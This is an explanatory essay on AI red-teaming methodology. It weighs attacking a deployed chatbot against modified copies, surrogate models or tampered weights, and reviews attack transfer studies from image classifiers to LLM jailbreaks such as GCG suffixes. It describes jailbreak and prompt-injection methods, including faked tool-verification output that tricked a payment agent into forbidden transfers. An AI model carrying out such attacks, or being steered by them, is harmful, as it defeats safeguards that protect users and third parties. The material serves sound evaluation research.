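# Should Safety Evaluators Attack a Modified AI System or the Deployed One?

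## What does it mean to attack a modified system?

Developers of AI chatbots and outside evaluators attack these systems to test their safeguards. They can attack the product the public will use or a version modified for the test. For example, a tester might have 200 hours to find out whether a new chatbot will help a user build a weapon. She could use them to attack the released chatbot, where filters block suspicious messages and the company can close her account, or a copy with the filters switched off.

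She will probably get harmful answers sooner and more often from the copy. Some attacks that work on the copy would fail against the released product because a filter would catch them. The released product may also have weaknesses that the copy lacks, for instance in a web-browsing tool that nobody connected to the copy. The better choice depends on what she wants to know.

### What the tester attacks, and how she counts

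A safety evaluator's work is called red-teaming. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trace the word to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team fixed the gaps the red team found. They compare running an ordinary benchmark to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

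Much of the red-teaming of chatbots looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to set up a phishing website, then explain it once the user presents the request as part of a novel. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a recipe, automatic or trivial for a person to follow, that turns any question into an input whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. Testers value a universal jailbreak more than a trick that works once because it can get any help the model is able to give.

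The model's own refusals are seldom the only protection. A safeguard pipeline is a model together with classifiers, smaller programs that score what goes in and what comes out. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write it as a wrapper around the model. Let q be the user's message and m(q) the model's answer. An input classifier gives the message a harm score f_q(q) between 0 and 1, an output classifier gives the answer a score f_r(m(q)), and each has a threshold, t_q and t_r. Then:

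pipeline's reply to q = m(q), if f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r; otherwise an empty reply.

If both thresholds are 0.5, a message that scores 0.3 reaches the model, but if the model complies and its answer scores 0.7, the user never sees that answer. To succeed, an attacker needs one input that passes the first check and produces a harmful answer that passes the second. McKenzie and colleagues judge that answer against the original request, not the disguised one, so an attack that passes every filter but produces a useless answer does not count.

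The deployed system is the whole product an attacker faces, including the model, filters, settings, tools, monitoring and account enforcement. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, the product built on it, and the system around that product, which includes the engineering staff and the users. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case checks customers' identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to fix the vulnerabilities it learns of. Because such a system keeps changing, a tester who gets access before release is often working on an approximation of it, even when nobody has modified anything on purpose.

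Testers usually report results as an attack success rate. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate mostly counts goals met, not attacks that worked. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and makes 50 attempts at each. If 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests, her success rate is 30% of requests or 0.8% of attempts. Repetition alone can raise the first figure. A request that gets through with probability p on each try gets through at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 tries. This matters a lot when the two systems allow different numbers of tries, as they will if the released one bans accounts and the copy does not.

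The human or automatic judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

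### Notation

Let D be the deployed system and M be any modified system that an evaluator attacks in its place. A(D) and A(M) are the sets of all inputs that succeed against D and M, respectively.

An "input" here has to mean everything the attacker sends, which may be a whole conversation from a fresh account, because a message that works on the first day may fail once the company has flagged the user. A chatbot's replies also vary from one try to the next, so "succeed" needs a fixed cut-off, such as at least one try in a hundred.

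Nobody ever sees all of A(M) or A(D). In 200 hours, the tester finds a few members of one of them. If she then runs an input that worked on M against D, that is a replay. If the input works on D unchanged, the attack has transferred, and the input belongs to both sets. Some inputs are in A(M) but not in A(D) because only the filter missing from M would have stopped them, while an attack through the browsing tool, which M also lacks, can only be in A(D).

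### Three levels of access

With black-box access the tester sends messages and reads replies, as any customer does. With grey-box access she also sees part of what happens inside, such as the fact that a blocked answer scored 0.7. With white-box access she sees everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (how a small change to the input would change the output). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the usual reasons for studying the two extremes: white-box attacks test a system against the worst-case adversary, and black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

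Authors define the levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list it under black-box. For pipelines, McKenzie and colleagues also consider whether the attacker can tell which component blocked a message, which the usual scale leaves out. An attacker who knows that the input filter stopped her can work on that filter alone. Readers therefore learn rather little from the label alone, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose the access and methods they used.

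Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model without its safety training, or to a system with its classifiers disabled, as black-box access. This is right because the tester still sees only outputs, even though they come from a different system. Access concerns what the tester can see, while modification concerns what she attacks, so either can be extensive when the other is minimal.

### Six ways to modify a system

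The mildest modification reveals internals that the product hides. The copy answers every message exactly as D would, so A(M) and A(D) are the same set, and only the search changes. A customer learns only that a filter blocked her message, while a tester can see that rewording it brought the filter's score down from 0.9 to 0.6, so she knows she is getting closer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave government testers live classifier scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

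Evaluators can go further and remove a protective layer. They can switch off the classifiers, suspend account bans, or replace the released model with a helpful-only model, a version that complies with requests the released one refuses. They do this mostly to see what each layer contributes. Wang and colleagues observe that one strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another, and that two safeguards which stop and miss the same requests may be no better than one. A test of the full stack can miss both problems. The helpful-only model also gives graders an example of a fully compliant answer to compare others against.

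An evaluator can also attack a different model, called a surrogate, in the hope that the attacks will work on the target too. Chouldechova and colleagues formally distinguish direct attacks, which are constructed using the target itself, from transfer attacks, which are constructed using another system. Surrogates are practical because anyone can download an open model, study its weights and query it at length without a company watching. Real attackers can do the same, so an evaluator who works this way is partly imitating them. But a surrogate has no built-in relation to the target. A filters-off copy at least contains the same model as the product, whereas a surrogate's A(M) might overlap heavily with A(D) or hardly at all.

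Tampering means changing the model's weights or internal activations, and not only its input. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, as does *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests. The attacker may, for example, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples of compliance with harmful requests. If the developer publishes the weights, real attackers can do the same, so the test hardly departs from real conditions. If the weights stay secret, Che and colleagues justify tampering by the engineering principle that safety-critical things should face stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, for several times their intended load. Che and colleagues hope the results will give clues about prompt attacks nobody has invented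 yet.

The evaluator can also weaken a defence gradually instead of removing it. In the pipeline above, she might raise the output threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7, letting through a few more answers each time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for managing severe risks, recommends loosening thresholds as one way to compensate for the fact that a determined criminal may work much longer than the company's red team. This is sensible, but it requires an estimate of how many extra hours of attack a threshold of 0.6 represents, and there is no obvious way to make one.

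The last modification tests the red team. An evaluator plants a flaw, perhaps a rare phrase that makes the filter pass anything, and checks whether the team finds it. The mechanism resembles what NIST calls a trojan, a change to a model that is hard to detect and alters its behaviour on an attacker's signal, but here the flaw does no harm. If a team misses most of the planted flaws, its report that it found no real ones is weak evidence that none exist.

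Evaluators can combine these. A copy with no input filter and a visible output score is modified twice over.

### Three reasons to attack

*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two purposes for the institute's testing: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A developer who wants to justify a release may need testing for a more demanding purpose, to support a claim that no practical attack exists. The tester with 200 hours should spend them differently for each of these three purposes.

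An evaluator who wants to find flaws to repair is usually better off attacking the modified copy. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red-teaming as an existence proof, meaning that a single good example is useful even without a failure rate. She can collect more examples per hour with filters off or scores visible. A weakness in the model that a filter masks may still be worth repairing, because the filter may fail. A false lead mainly wastes the developer's time.

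Estimating the risk from real attackers, by contrast, requires measuring how much effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues plot, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards, and then ask how many would-be criminals would put in those hours. Hours measured on the filters-off copy leave out the work of beating the filters, so they make misuse look easier than it is. This favours testing D, or something very close to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general case for black-box audits on the ground that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Wang and colleagues add that a realistic attacker on a closed product has a limited number of queries, since the company can fix the vulnerability or ban the user. Clymer and colleagues do not insist on the exact product, however, and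 have their red team attack proxy safeguards, which their argument requires to be no harder to beat than the real ones.

The claim that no practical attack exists is the hardest to support, and neither of her two options supports it well. If she attacks D for 200 hours and finds nothing, she has shown only that 200 hours of her attacks were not enough. Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst there is. They note that there are vastly more 20-token strings (a token is a word or piece of a word) than particles in the known universe. She would learn more by failing against an M that is easier to break than D, provided that any attack that works on D would also work on M. The filters-off copy is probably too easy to break, and breaking it would not show whether anyone can get the same answer past the filters. A copy with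 slightly loosened thresholds and visible scores suits her better, because it makes attacks easier to find but she could still fail to break it.

Even then, the claim is only that nobody could find a string in A(D) with the resources they were willing to spend. Among that many strings some will surely work, so A(D) is not empty. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the attackers' methods and resources as well as on the system.

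## What can an attack on one system show about another?

The answer depends on the overlap between A(M) and A(D), the sets of inputs that work as attacks on the modified system M and the deployed system D. If every attack that works on D also works on M, then A(D) lies inside A(M), and M is a relaxation of D. The term comes from mathematical optimisation, where people replace a hard problem with an easier one that keeps all the original solutions and adds new ones. In this case, if no attack works on M, none works on D either. But an attack that works on M may not work on D, and the tester has to try it on D to find out.

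An input that works on M but not on D is a false alarm, and one that works on D but not on M is a missed attack. A relaxation can produce any number of false alarms but no missed attacks. If M is stricter than D, say because its filters block at lower scores, any attack that works on M will also work on D, but D may still be vulnerable even if every attack on M fails. With most surrogates, some inputs work only on M and others only on D, so both errors are possible and the result of an attack on M does not by itself prove whether D is vulnerable.

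| How the sets relate | Example of M | If an attack works on M | If no attack on M exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(M) and A(D) are the same | Copy with visible filter scores | It works on D | None exists on D |
| A(D) lies inside A(M) | Copy without a blocking filter | It may be a false alarm | None exists on D |
| A(M) lies inside A(D) | Copy with stricter filters | It works on D | D may still have some |
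| Neither contains the other | Most surrogates | It may be a false alarm | D may still have some |

### Filters that only block

Removing a filter gives a relaxation if the filter does nothing but block. In the pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues define, a message q gets either the model's unaltered answer, m(q), or an empty reply, which is never harmful. So if q succeeds against the pipeline, the user received m(q), and the bare model would have given the same harmful answer. The argument also holds when responses vary randomly. On any one try, the pipeline delivers a harmful answer only if the model produces one and the filters let it through, so the pipeline is no more likely to deliver a harmful answer than the model is to produce one. Loosening a filter, for example by raising its blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, also gives a relaxation, because any answer that scores below 0.5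 also scores below 0.6.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how many false alarms this can produce, using a simulated bank whose AI agent could transfer money. Members of the public had competed for prizes by trying to talk the agent into paying someone it should not. Uchibeke, whose company makes the defence under test, replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without a rule-based check that stops any payment outside the agent's permissions. At the three contest levels where the agent could pay only listed recipients, 68,970 attempts ran both with and without the check. The agent sent money to a forbidden recipient in 105 of these attempts without the check and in none with it. A tester who attacked only the copy without the check would therefore have reported 105 false alarms.

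### Layers that do more than block

The proof fails once a layer changes the model's input or what it can do. McKenzie and colleagues mention defences that paraphrase the user's message before passing it to the model. If r(q) is the paraphrase, D answers with m(r(q)), while a copy without the paraphraser answers with m(q), and either answer could be harmful without the other being harmful. For example, a badly garbled request might be unintelligible to the bare model but clear after paraphrasing. The inclusion also fails if the copy lacks a tool, such as the web browser in the earlier example.

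Attackers can also exploit a protective layer. In Uchibeke's contest, some participants imitated the output of a tool for verifying recipients, to make it seem that verification had already happened. They made 103 such attempts, all at the level with three permitted recipients. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations at that level without the payment check, this trick accounted for 111 of the 113 forbidden payments and worked on seven of the 14 models. A tester who had left out the verification step to simplify her copy might have missed this attack, the most productive in the collection, because fake verification output would probably have had less effect on the agent.

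Even a filter that only blocks can change what a model does next if the conversation continues. At the level where Uchibeke's agent had no permission to pay anyone, models often called the payment tool again after a refusal, so 4,960 attempts produced 9,385 refused calls. A refusal changes the model's situation, so the model may then do things the unfiltered copy would never do. The proof holds for a single message, or for a product that ends the conversation whenever it blocks something.

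Changing the model itself removes the guarantee. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks as full conversations at the three restricted levels, again without the check. Of these, 73 beat at least one of the 14 models, 33 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. For each of those 33, a tester using any other model as a surrogate would have missed the attack. How often attacks carry over depends on the pair of models, and partly on whether their gradients point in similar directions. Tampering gives no logical guarantee either. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually did at least as well as prompts, but a new kind of prompt could break that pattern.

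### Failing to find an attack

Even if M is a perfect relaxation of D, a failed search shows only that the inputs the tester tried did not work on M. Those inputs would also have failed on D, but someone attacking D would have chosen different inputs in response to D's replies.

An input that fails once may still succeed if the evaluator tries it again. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no disguise or rewording. Such requests seldom succeeded on a single try, but for about 42% of the 50, a manual check found at least one success among the 100 answers.

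How much a failed search should reassure an evaluator depends on the probability u that the search would succeed if the system were unsafe, and the probability s that it would succeed if the system were acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a failed search multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − u)/(1 − s). If u = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. If s is 0.85 instead, they fall by only a third.

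The same formula works when a search of M is used to judge D. If M is as easy to break as the filters-off copy probably is, s is nearly as high as u, and neither success nor failure in the search is much evidence about D.

### Whether the detour saves time

When the aim is simply to find attacks that work on D, a false alarm costs only the time it takes to find and replay it. Say the tester needs h hours to find an attack on M and c hours to replay it on D, and a share t of the attacks, the transfer rate, work there. Working attacks then arrive at a rate of

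t / (h + c) per hour.

If searching D directly takes H hours per attack on average, searching M first is faster when t is greater than (h + c)/H.

If a direct search of D takes 400 hours per attack, the tester with 200 hours can expect to find half an attack and has a 39% chance of finding at least one. On M she finds an attack every 10 hours and spends one more hour replaying it on D, so she can try about 18. If 5% of them transfer, she can expect 0.91 working attacks and has a 60% chance of at least one. The two plans yield the same expected number of working attacks when the transfer rate t is 11/400, or 2.75%.

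These numbers are invented, but transfer can be much better than that. McKenzie and colleagues built attacks on a stand-in pipeline and succeeded on 33% of a set of especially harmful requests against a target pipeline they had never queried. (That is a share of requests, so it is only roughly comparable to t.)

M's advantage depends on how long each replay takes. If D bans accounts, and each replay therefore takes 10 hours instead of one, the break-even rate rises to 5% and M loses its whole advantage. Making M easier to attack helps only up to a point. With one-hour replays, cutting h from 10 hours to one lets the tester get through a candidate every two hours instead of every 11, but she is worse off than before if t drops below 0.9%. It may well drop, because a larger share of the attacks that work on a weaker M are likely to be false alarms.

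The percentages also depend on the assumption that working attacks turn up independently and at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process. The chance of finding none is then e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number, so an expected half an attack gives a 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, chance of finding at least one. Related attacks aren't independent, because they tend to fail together. If all 18 are versions of one trick, a single filter for that trick will stop them all. The expected number of working attacks is still about 0.9, but the chance of at least one is only 5%. If the 18 are versions of three such tricks, the chance is 14%, and t would have to be about 15% for M to match the direct search.

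Uchibeke's results suggest this problem is serious in practice. Across all runs at the restricted levels without the check, including some that had no matching run with it, the agent made 140 forbidden payments. These came from 24 of the 790 sessions that participants had played, and one session produced 67 of them. A tester should probably prefer three unrelated attacks to 18 variants of one, even if the variants are quicker to find.

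The formula slightly understates the value of attacking M in one respect, because it counts only attacks that work on D unchanged. A tester whose replay fails can try to adapt the attack, which may take far less than 400 hours.

### Attacks chosen because they worked

The tester cannot determine t from her results on M. She kept these attacks because they succeeded against M, and attacks selected this way will tend to do worse on D.

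Part of the reason is luck. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that randomly changes a prompt until a version gets a harmful answer. The researchers then ran the successful versions another 100 times on the same models, at a setting that lets answers vary. The prompts worked again only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. A tester who replayed such prompts once each on D would see most fail, and might credit D's filters with failures that would have happened on M too.

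*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how large this bias can be in a simple case. In its example, a proposed change makes an AI system one unit worse, and the test of the change has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The test is accurate on average, but when the change appears to help and is therefore accepted, the test overstates its effect by an average of about 1.53 units.

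The tester can filter out lucky successes with fairly little effort by rerunning each attack on M before she spends an hour replaying it on D. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts ten times each on 20 open models. They used a prompt's average score over the ten answers on one model to predict whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on another. The predictions were generally better for pairs of models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. An attack that works nine times in ten on M is therefore a better candidate for replay than one that worked once, especially if M closely resembles D.

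Some attacks also depend on peculiarities of M or of the test, a problem that rerunning them under identical conditions does not solve. *JailWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, took prompts that had worked in at least one simulated scene and tried them in up to 20. Fewer prompts kept working as the number of scenes grew, partly because some relied on how a particular scene began.

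Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found something similar with ordinary language tests. They removed the questions that a chosen model found easy and gave the rest to a range of models. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with a strong model, none scored above 45%, so questions that were hard for one model were generally hard for the others. But scores fell disproportionately for models built on the same base as the chosen one. Similarly, attacks selected against M will probably succeed more often on D than prompts picked at random, but less often than they did on M.

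Selection also distorts the choice between several modified systems. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. Similarly, if three surrogates each have a true transfer rate of 5% and the tester replays 20 attacks from each, the best-looking surrogate will show a rate of about 9% on average. The tester should therefore run fresh replays before relying on that rate.

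### What 60 failed replays rule out

Suppose the tester replays 60 attacks on D and all of them fail. If the replays are independent and the true transfer rate is t, the chance of this result is (1 − t)^60, which falls to 5% when t is 4.9%. The tester therefore can't rule out a transfer rate of up to about 5% at 95% confidence. For n failures in a row, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that their operations never cause it.

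Finding and replaying 60 attacks would take this tester 660 hours, and she has 200. In that time she could find and replay 18, and if all 18 failed, t could still be as high as 15%. To show that t is below the break-even rate of 2.75%, she would need 108 failures in a row, which would take nearly 1,200 hours. She will have to choose between M and D largely on judgement, or on transfer rates from earlier tests of similar systems.

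The limit is also easy to misuse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds adopted out of caution may backfire in later calculations. Someone who put the 5% limit into the example above would conclude, just after watching 60 attacks fail, that another 200 hours on M offers a 60% chance of success. A figure that is pessimistic for a developer worried about D is optimistic for a tester deciding whether to keep using M.

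Related attacks weaken the conclusion further. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages the tester sends, because she bases each attempt on the one before. In Uchibeke's test, 69,297 attempts at the restricted levels produced no forbidden payments with the payment check in place. If the attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.0043%. But they came from 790 sessions, so Uchibeke reports 3/790, or 0.38%, which is almost 90 times as high. If the tester's 60 replays came from six campaigns, and the attacks in each campaign either all succeeded or all failed, the limit would be about 39%.

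More replays cannot put an upper limit on the danger from attacks that the search would never produce. Kaur points out that finding no harm from one kind of input places no limit on the harm from another kind, because the harmful inputs may all be ones that the test almost never includes. If all 60 attacks were typed messages, their failure doesn't show whether a malicious web page would work on D. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends also asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients.

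## When do attacks found on a substitute model carry over?

In the earlier example, the tester needed at least 2.75% of her attacks to transfer. The actual rate may be far higher or far lower, depending on the surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between image classifiers, the programs that name what a picture shows, the rate ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Researchers have studied transfer between image classifiers the longest, and their results help to explain the less consistent results for chatbots.

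### Transfer between image classifiers

A small change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with the first study of whether other classifiers also mislabel the altered picture. That study used only handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can train her own substitute for the target model. She generates inputs, collects the target's labels for them, trains the substitute on those labels, and then attacks the substitute, whose gradients she can see. Papernot and colleagues used this method against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

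Liu and colleagues tested larger models, using five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They altered each photograph to fool one network, then showed it to the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the photographs altered to fool one network also fooled another, depending on the pair.

Whether the attacks carried over depended heavily on the size of the alteration. Pixel values in these photographs differed from the originals by about 23 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. When the difference was less than 2, every photograph still fooled the network under attack, but no more than 16% fooled any other network.

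Making a second network produce a particular mistake was much harder. When Liu and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance, such as "sea lion" for a picture of a pug, an attack built on one network produced that label on another at most 4% of the time. Attacks built on four networks at once produced the chosen label on a fifth network 11% to 46% of the time. These attacks altered the images more, by about 30, but single-network attacks of that size reached only 5%, so most of the improvement came from using several networks.

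A jailbreaker also wants a particular result, a useful answer to a harmful question, although many wordings of it would do. The low rates for chosen labels are therefore probably the better guide to what a tester can expect from a single surrogate, which is a reason to search on several at once.

An evaluator also shouldn't assume that a defence will stop an attack just because the surrogates lacked that defence. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), attacks built on four ordinary networks, without using any information about the defences, fooled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average.

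### How the angle between gradients affects transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer with a short calculation. A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is, so the attacker wants to raise D's loss, but she can only see M's. Let g_M and g_D be the gradients of the two losses, i.e. the directions in which a small change to the input raises each loss fastest. She takes a step of length ε along M's gradient, which changes the input by

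δ = ε × g_M / ‖g_M‖,

where ‖g_M‖ is the gradient's length. If the step is small, D's loss changes by roughly the dot product of δ and g_D. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

rise in D's loss ≈ ε × ‖g_D‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who could see D's internals would step along g_D itself. Her cosine would be 1 and she would gain ε × ‖g_D‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that the surrogate attack keeps.

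Suppose D mislabels a picture once its loss has risen by 0.5, and ‖g_D‖ is 5. A white-box attacker needs a step of 0.1. If the cosine is 0.1, the same step along the surrogate's gradient raises D's loss by only 0.05, so the tester needs a step of 1.0, ten times as long. She may not be allowed such a large change. The approximation may also be inaccurate at that size, because it holds only for small steps or a nearly linear loss.

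Liu and colleagues measured even smaller cosines between real networks. The averages between their five networks were 0.01 to 0.04, and they described the gradients as almost orthogonal, yet their transfer rates were 61% to 95%. Part of the explanation is that 0.01 is a large cosine in a space with so many dimensions. A photograph of the usual size for these networks, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, consists of about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,000, or 0.0026. The gradients were therefore roughly 4 to 15 times better aligned than two random directions would be. This fits their finding that random noise transferred much worse than their attacks.

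The rest of the answer concerns larger changes to the original picture, where the calculation no longer applies. Liu and colleagues mapped the region around one photograph in which each network still gave the right label, and found that these regions had similar boundaries. A large enough step in a reasonably good direction therefore takes the picture outside all of them, and every network mislabels it. This is probably why the larger alterations transferred and the tiny ones mostly didn't.

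The formula also implies that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other between the same two models. The angle between their gradients is the same in both directions, but ‖g_D‖ depends only on the target. A model that reacts sharply to small changes is therefore easier to attack from any surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on simple classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogate attack came closer to matching a white-box attack on the target when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Smoother surrogates, which they produced by penalising complexity during training, worked better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. An attack on a less smooth model tends to exploit a local quirk that other models don't share. Attacks on the smooth surrogates needed larger changes but carried over more often, so the surrogate that is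 easiest to break may not be the most useful one.

### Why the account is weaker for text

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so an attacker can use the gradient only to pick which substitutions are worth trying. Two language models may also split the same sentence into different tokens and represent each token with lists of numbers of different lengths. Their gradients then belong to different spaces, and the angle between them is undefined.

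The jumps alone might not matter much. Demontis and colleagues repeated their experiment on Android malware detectors that use 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could switch on up to 30 features but couldn't switch any off, and the main findings held up. But all their classifiers used the same list of features, and language models share no such list.

Attacks can fail to transfer even when the input is smooth. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports such failures in models that read both pictures and text, though an attacker can adjust those pictures as finely as any that Liu and colleagues used. I therefore wouldn't blame discreteness alone. It may matter as much that the attacker has a harder goal, which is to get a whole harmful answer instead of one wrong label.

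### Mixed results for language models

Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known transferable attack on chatbots, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. GCG uses white-box access to find a suffix, a short string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. They built suffixes on small open models, and some also worked on commercial chatbots. In a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University discussed jailbreaks that moved from small open models to frontier systems. Fredrikson, who coauthored the GCG paper and now heads the testing company Gray Swan, may well have meant those 2023 results, so the interview is little evidence that such attacks still work on the strongest systems.

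Other researchers have had less success with transfer. Angell and colleagues describe it as inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. They cite Schaeffer's paper and *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, built attacks on four models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and replayed them on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The best method succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Two methods that reword the harmful request also transferred well, which the survey attributes to prompting strategies that do not depend on a particular model. This resembles what Demontis and colleagues found with smooth surrogates, in that attacks carry over better when they exploit weaknesses that models share than when they exploit those specific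 to one model.

A rate of 43% is far above the tester's break-even rate. However, all three targets were open models of modest size, and two of the four surrogates were much larger. The tester would usually do the reverse, developing attacks on a small open model and using them against a well-defended product.

Attacks can transfer between two models much more often in one direction than in the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. For the one pair they compared in both directions, suffixes from Llama 3.2, the model with the stronger safety training, worked on Qwen 2.5 much more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Transfers from Qwen to Llama were so rare that none of the factors they studied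 predicted them. If this pattern is general, a tester who chooses a weakly protected substitute because it is quick to break will find many attacks, but few of them will carry over.

### Predicting which attacks will transfer

Ball and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes the suffixes that carry over. They relied on a model's refusal direction, v, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. For a request p and a suffix s, they defined

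push = a(p) · v − a(p + s) · v,

where a(p) stands for the model's activations on the request alone and a(p + s) for its activations with the suffix attached. A large push means that the suffix has moved the model a long way from refusing.

Most of their analysis concerned attacks transferred from one request to another on the same model. In those cases, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. How similar the two requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation. The push also predicted success when attacks were transferred from Llama to Qwen.

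They then changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push, which raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% of request–suffix pairs. The change was the best of several settings they tried, so the real improvement is probably a little smaller. A developer can use the push as a practical guide because she can measure activations in her own model, but an outside tester attacking a closed product can't measure it there.

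Angell and colleagues could better predict whether attacks would transfer between two models when the models were similar. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representations, and calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. No pair of models with a high overlap had poor predictions, but some pairs with a low overlap also had good ones. The relationship between overlap and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

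Their measure of prediction is the probability that an attack that works on the target scored higher on the surrogate than an attack that fails on the target. This is easy to confuse with a transfer rate, but the two can differ widely. If only 2% of attacks transferred, but these always had the highest scores on the surrogate, the measure would be a perfect 1. A tester therefore can't tell from a good value whether enough attacks will work to make the surrogate worthwhile.

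Angell and colleagues then tried to make better surrogates, much as Papernot and colleagues had done for images. They trained a surrogate to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one of three pairs, and rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the surrogate then did better on the target, whether they were ready-made jailbreaks or suffixes built on the surrogate.

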